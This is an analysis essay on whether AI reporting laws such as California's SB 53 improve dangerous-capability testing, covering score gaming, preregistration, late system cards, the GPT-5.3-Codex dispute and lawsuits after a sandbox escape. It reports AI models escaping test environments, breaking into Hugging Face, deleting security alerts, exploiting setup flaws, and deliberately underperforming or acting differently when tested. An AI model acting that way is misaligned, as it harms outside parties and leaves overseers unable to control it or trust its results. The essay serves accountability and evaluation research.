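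Moonshot built and ran the test itself, so outsiders can't check the comparison. They also can't tell whether the cuts weakened the model's hacking ability in general or mainly on this kind of task. On December 8, AISI published results from its new cyber ranges. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls Kimi the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level, although neither model completed the hardest range. AISI tested the released model but not the version without the cuts, so its comparison doesn't show how much the cuts achieved. Still, someone who had seen only Moonshot's announcement could easily have been too reassured.

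A reporting law probably did not prompt the cuts. Moonshot said it did not want an open model to extend the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks. It was also under pressure from Washington, and Kimi K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers. Maier suggests asking other developers to publish the same with-and-without comparison. This would be a good addition to a transparency report because it shows what a safeguard changed as well as the final score.

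Developers can also get a misleadingly low danger score without intending to, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

### What would show that the rules work

Researchers could judge whether reporting rules improve testing by comparing a developer's score on a test of dangerous capabilities with the score that a well-funded outside team gets from the same model. If the gap between the scores shrank after a rule took effect, developers would probably be trying harder. This gap would be a better measure of test quality than the number of tests, which a company can raise by adding easy ones.

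Some changes in testing were already under way before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute them to the law. Tests of usefulness, such as coding tests, could serve as a partial control, because the law doesn't require companies to report them. If developers began putting more effort into elicitation on danger tests but not on coding tests, the law would be a more likely cause. Comparing companies or models above and below the law's thresholds would be harder, because there are few of them, and a company that improves its testing for one model will probably use the same methods for the rest.

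Officials could learn more by using random selection. The EU AI Office, for example, could randomly choose half of a developer's evaluations, tell the developer in advance that it will repeat those, and later repeat some of the others too. If the developer's scores were more accurate on the evaluations it expected the office to repeat, the prospect of checking had improved the tests. To measure the effect of publication itself, New York's AI office could apply a new disclosure requirement to randomly chosen models first, if its powers allow that.

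The machine-readable reports that Illinois will require from 2027 could help researchers detect gaming. An unusual number of danger scores just below companies' thresholds would be suspicious, as was the cluster of restaurant inspection scores at 90 in Los Angeles.

#### Rules that reward better tests

Preregistration would address selective reporting. Before testing, a developer would file the model version, the number of runs, the tools, the time limit and the score that would change its decision. Reuel and colleagues include preregistration in their reporting framework but assign commitments made before a test to separate registries, because published reports often don't show them. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and cap the number of private versions, for example at three at a time. A law could similarly require developers to disclose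 every run of a danger test.

The rule for interpreting a score matters too. For the 100-question test, the table shows how often a model that belongs above the line would avoid stronger safeguards under three rules. The strictest rule clears a model only if it scores 41 or lower, and a model with a true rate of 50% would score that low less than 5% of the time.

| Rule for clearing the model | Tested well (true rate 55%) | Tested weakly (rate falls to 45%) |
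|---|---|---|
| One run, score below 50 | 13% | 82% |
| Average of ten runs below 50 | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% |
| One run, score of 41 or lower | Under 1% | 24% |

Averaging ten runs almost eliminates luck, but it makes the result of a weak test look more certain. Requiring a clear margin helps in both cases. It also gives developers a reason to pay for longer tests. A safe model with a rate of 45% would pass the strict 100-question rule only about 24% of the time, but it would pass an equally strict test of 1,000 questions about 93% of the time. A dangerous model whose weak testing had lowered its rate to 45% would pass just as often, so outsiders would still need to check the elicitation.

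Held-out tests, whose questions an outside body keeps secret, make it harder to train a model specifically to do well on them. Such training can inflate scores on usefulness tests. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a closely related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. A developer could also lower a model's score on a familiar test of dangerous abilities by removing just enough training material, while leaving related abilities intact. Secret questions would make that harder if the outside body ran the test and had access to a version of the model without safeguards.

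Someone would have to pay for new questions as old ones leaked or became too easy. Every developer can use a good safety test, whoever paid for it, so each has a reason to wait for another to fund one. A company that does pay may want a say in the design. A charge on developers, like the one that will fund New York's AI office, could pay for an independent body to commission the tests, so that no single company chose the questions or decided when to replace them.

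## How published results have been used to hold developers to account

Even a good test makes a developer accountable only if someone acts on a bad result. Before 2026, no American law required developers to publish test results, so the earliest cases involve companies that had promised to publish them but did so late or never did.

### Late and missing system cards in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a system card, calling the release experimental and saying a card would follow. After researchers and journalists complained, Google published a short card about three weeks after the launch and a fuller one twelve days later. The complaints probably helped. When Reed and colleagues graded biology reporting later that year, they named Google's report on this model as one of three that were unusually detailed.

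In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the promises it made at the AI Seoul Summit. Google replied that it was keeping them. The promises set no deadline for publishing a model's test results, so neither side could prove its case.

When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it said the model was not a frontier model and so would not get a system card. In May, it published a web page with results from some of its safety tests and promised to update it regularly. The page covered topics such as harmful content and users' attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. It was a poor substitute for a system card because it left out tests of whether a model would help with biological weapons.

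xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on July 9, also without a card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI publicly within days, which is unusual between competitors. xAI published a card on August 20, six weeks after the launch. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that runs a tracker of which companies have kept their Seoul promises, had already pointed out in May that xAI had missed its own deadline for a final safety framework. xAI published that in August too.

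In all three cases, critics only had to notice that a document was missing, which takes much less expertise than finding a flaw in a test. A tracker like the Midas Project's works well for spotting missing documents, but it can't show whether a published card is any good. Google and xAI did publish the missing documents, but only after the public had been using their models for weeks.

Delays like Google's and xAI's could now violate California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new model. GPT-4.1 would be a harder case, because OpenAI said it was not a frontier model and outsiders can rarely tell whether a model exceeds the law's computing threshold.

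### GPT-5.3-Codex and the first accusation under SB 53

A watchdog first accused a developer of breaking SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on February 5, 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity.

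GPT-5.3-Codex had passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of the company's main hacking tests. In the most realistic test, which requires a complete attack on a simulated network, it solved 12 of the 15 scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had solved eight. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High capability level, but was applying the safeguards because it couldn't rule that out.

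The evidence was finely balanced. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it did not hack consistently enough, and it measured consistency mainly with the hacking benchmark CVE-Bench. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and the newer model scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be due to chance.

Results from outside testing were also mixed. In tests by the security firm Irregular, the new model succeeded at 86% of simulated network attacks, up from 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. But it did slightly worse than the older model at finding and exploiting flaws, and it solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI could have cited these results as a reason to avoid the High label, but it applied the label anyway.

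Because of the label, OpenAI monitored conversations for signs of serious hacking, sent some risky requests to a less capable model, and required people who often made such requests to verify their identity. Supporters of safety frameworks hope test results will lead to measures like these, although OpenAI was following its own policy and nobody outside the company had pressed it to act.

#### The disputed safeguards

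Those measures were meant to stop people from misusing the model. OpenAI's framework also calls for protection against a model that misbehaves, for example by deceiving its developers or hiding what it can do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards even though the High rating required them. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, the group argued that OpenAI had broken the law.

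OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said the extra safeguards apply only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the system card. It said its tests and its own experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

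Critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said he had read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing long tasks alone. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

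However one reads the framework, OpenAI treated uncertainty inconsistently. It applied cybersecurity safeguards because it couldn't rule out a dangerous level of ability, but it left out safeguards for autonomy because the model had not demonstrated the ability, while conceding that it had no definitive way to measure it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, it would probably have needed the extra safeguards.

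Both sides can cite the system card. In it, OpenAI wrote that the hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". This is awkward for the company because it had denied that the model had enough autonomy to matter, though a model can improve and still fall short. The card also reports that Apollo Research found the model rarely deceived people covertly. But the model sometimes underperformed deliberately on science questions, and in some cases it reasoned explicitly about avoiding restrictions on its release. The disputed safeguards are supposed to address deliberate underperformance, among other problems.

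#### What California did about it

The California attorney general's office, which is responsible for SB 53, told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. The office was still acquiring the expertise to enforce those laws. *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (Hu and Dastin, 2026) reported the same month that the office was setting up a unit to oversee AI. No lawsuit, settlement or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed by early December.

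Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. OpenAI could have amended its framework before the release. The Midas Project could then still have criticised the decision, but it would have had no legal complaint.

A prosecutor would nevertheless have had a difficult case. OpenAI could argue that it had read an unclear sentence in good faith, which would help it against a charge of making false statements. The attorney general may also have decided privately that OpenAI was right. But because the office doesn't announce complaints or decisions to drop them, other developers don't know which reading of such a promise the state would enforce.

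The episode partly supports the case for publication. The Midas Project could make a specific accusation within days, without having to dispute any test scores, because OpenAI had published both its promise and its conclusion about the model. But the office that received the complaint had no duty to answer it.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test of disclosure

In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, the models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged the following week that its models were responsible.

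SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons. The incident caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm, and it happened during a safety evaluation, which the law excludes. The second reason is less certain, because the Act excludes deception in a test designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Even without that exclusion, the incident would have been reportable as deception only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. State officials concluded that the incident did not meet the law's threshold.

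A reportable incident would not automatically have become public either, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to tell the public. They must notify California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. OpenAI spoke publicly within about a week of Hugging Face's announcement, so a report to the state might not have made the news public any sooner.

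The gap in the law matters more when no victim reports the incident. OpenAI has told California that it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the state Attorney General's Office filed against the company in November. The public knows few details of most of these incidents. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed failures to contain a model, and that other companies' silence does not mean they had none.

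#### A warning in February

OpenAI had already reported in the GPT-5.3-Codex card that, in two simulated networks, the model reached its goal by exploiting mistakes in OpenAI's setup instead of solving the intended problem. In one network, the model also deleted the security alerts it had triggered. OpenAI fixed both mistakes, and in the network where it had deleted alerts, the model kept trying similar things without success.

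It would be unfair to claim that a careful reader in February could have predicted the July incident, since the simulated networks were very unlike the open internet and different models broke into Hugging Face. But the finding did give a regulator good reason to ask how OpenAI made sure that models with hacking skills stayed inside their tests. SB 53 did not make any official responsible for reading the card and asking this.

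The public could learn less about the models that broke into Hugging Face, because one was unreleased and SB 53 keeps summaries of internal-use risks confidential.

#### Whether the models were "Critical"

The breach also raised the question of whether OpenAI's models had reached Critical, the higher level in its framework. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt development of such a model until it had specified suitable safeguards.

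Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that several critics thought the models had crossed that threshold. Johnston said a plain reading of the framework suggested they had, because the models had worked alone over a weekend, trying different approaches. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that if the incident did not count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

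The first definition is hard to apply to a single break-in because it requires a model to find flaws "of all severity levels". Johnston acknowledged that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been serious enough. The second definition fits better, since the models chose a target that nobody had given them, but it also requires the target to be well defended, and the framework has no measure of that. The published facts make it plausible that the models met the second definition, but an outsider can't confirm it.

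OpenAI didn't answer when Nolan asked whether the models were Critical. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review. OpenAI later paused training of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. It described the pause as a response to an incident, so the pause doesn't settle whether the July models had crossed the threshold.

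OpenAI promised to "halt" after a Critical rating only until it had "specified" the safeguards and security standards it would need. It might therefore have been able to resume long before it could meet them.

OpenAI had said in February that the extra safeguards were unnecessary for a model without long-range autonomy. The incident also weakened that defence, because the models that broke into Hugging Face acted on their own for days. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI had since made a different document its official framework under SB 53, so his question had less legal force than it would have had in February.

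### When companies rewrite their promises

A company can avoid breaking a promise by withdrawing it first. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Version 3, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to do so regardless of what competitors did.

Anthropic had hoped to use its capability thresholds to persuade governments and competitors to act. If a test showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company would tighten its own safeguards and cite the result as evidence that others should do the same. It conceded in February that this had largely failed. Its models often came close to a threshold without clearly passing it, and a company that is unsure about its own results has a weak case for asking others to accept new burdens. Anthropic also blamed a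 political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety.

This is unusually direct evidence about whether published results lead to government action, because it comes from a company that wanted the government to act. Anthropic added safeguards to its own products on the basis of ambiguous results, but Congress did not act on those results.

Anthropic also argued that it could not meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND study which found that no one can currently protect a model against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its commitments on paper by defining the higher levels of protection so that they were easy to reach, but it said that would have defeated the policy's purpose. That is a fair point, and revising the policy openly is better than quietly weakening it. But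 a promise to pause was most valuable in the situation Anthropic describes, where a company can't make its model safe enough and its competitors won't stop.

SB 53 is a weak check on such changes because it only requires developers to publish a justification. The RSP may not be the document that counts under the law, since Anthropic says it meets the requirements of laws like SB 53 through public documents, including a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI divided its documents similarly three months later. The promises critics quote most often therefore tend to be in the documents a state would find hardest to enforce.

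The Future of Life Institute's 2026 AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain red lines, KQED reported. The institute campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, so it has a stake in the finding, but anyone can check it by comparing old and new versions of the policies. The finding counts against the view that publication will cause a race to the top, because customers who care about a promise to pause can't reward the company that kept it if all four leading developers have retreated.

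The sharpest public response came in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against doing so. The organisers cited the dropped commitment. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so damage to its reputation could cost it money. It does not appear to have restored the commitment.

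The signatories relied on what Anthropic had promised and what it was building, and made little use of its dangerous capability scores. The critics of GPT-5.3-Codex did much the same. Most people can understand a broken or withdrawn promise, but few can judge whether a score of 0.58 on a virology test is alarming.

### What investigators and plaintiffs rely on

Government inquiries multiplied after the Hugging Face incident. *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack* (Whitford, 2026) reports that 15 Republican attorneys general opened one in August 2026. In a letter to OpenAI on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) accused the company of failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. The complaint concerned how OpenAI had run a test, and SB 53 requires the company to publish almost nothing about that.

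California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Around the same time, Bonta said his team was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

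#### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law. Neither law was written for AI, and the complaint's cover does not cite SB 53. A violation of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, but SB 53 itself provides only for financial penalties. The older laws also let a court order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which probably matters more to the state than a fine.

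The state's argument depends heavily on what OpenAI told the public. The California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI misled the public by giving assurances that it tested its models under strict control and constant supervision. The state also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, missed signs that its agents had already escaped.

In the lawsuit, the state uses OpenAI's published safety claims mostly as evidence of deception. The state investigated because of the incident, which it could then compare with OpenAI's earlier statements. If OpenAI had said nothing about its test environment, Bonta could still have argued that the testing was a nuisance, but he would have had a harder time arguing that anyone was misled.

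To show that OpenAI knew about the danger, the state also cites the fact that the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A system card that rates a model High for hacking could be used in court in the same way. That is reasonable, since a company that knows about a danger should take more care. But it gives a company's lawyers a reason to recommend shorter cards, and SB 53 would let the company publish much less than OpenAI did for GPT-5.3-Codex. A law that specified what developers must report would reduce the temptation to leave results out.

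Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that OpenAI said the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. There is some truth in that, because a company that admits to incidents is easier to sue than one that keeps quiet. OpenAI also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, but the state alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A court has yet to decide who is right. If the state's account is accurate, even a prosecutor with a subpoena has struggled to get information that reporting rules might have produced routinely.

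*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Most people affected by a breach like the one at Hugging Face never agreed to take part in a test.

#### The nonprofits' lawsuit and the federal inquiry

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits led by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen brought their own case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face incident, then describes others, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia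 police. It cites news coverage for these incidents. The plaintiffs also quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

Test results could still become important in that case. To win an order against five companies, the plaintiffs will presumably have to show that each company's future models are dangerous, and past incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are weak evidence about Meta's. Published evaluations would be an obvious source of evidence, but the plaintiffs would have little to use against companies that publish few of them.

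The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) describes demands for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The commission has not said that a published test result prompted the inquiry. It is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, so the companies' claims in their system cards could matter later, much as OpenAI's assurances do in California.

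An earlier lawsuit was more closely related to testing. Barmann reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, contending that it had released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. A company can answer such a claim by showing that it tested thoroughly, so lawsuits like this one give companies a reason to test carefully and keep good records, even though the threat of litigation may discourage them from publishing results frankly.

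### Outcomes by type

The table sorts the cases by their outcomes as of early December 2026. OpenAI's changes after the summer's incidents count as a policy change, although OpenAI was under pressure from several sources and no published score appears to have prompted them.

| Outcome | Case | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Gemini 2.5 Pro, released without a system card | Google published a short card after about three weeks, then a fuller one |
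| Correction | Grok 4, released without a system card | xAI published one after six weeks |
| Policy change | GPT-4.1, released without a system card | OpenAI published no card, but opened a web page with some safety test results |
| Policy change | OpenAI's loss-of-control incidents | OpenAI paused some training, introduced safety cases and admitted outside assessors |
| Official inquiry | Hugging Face incident | At least 16 state attorneys general investigated, and California's lawsuit is pending |
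| Official inquiry | Safety incidents and safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI | The FTC issued subpoenas |
| Penalty | No known case | No developer appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 |
| None known | GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards | California neither confirmed nor denied an investigation |
| None known | Whether OpenAI's July models were "Critical" | OpenAI did not answer when asked |
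| None known | Weakened promises to pause | Critics objected, but Anthropic does not appear to have restored its commitment |
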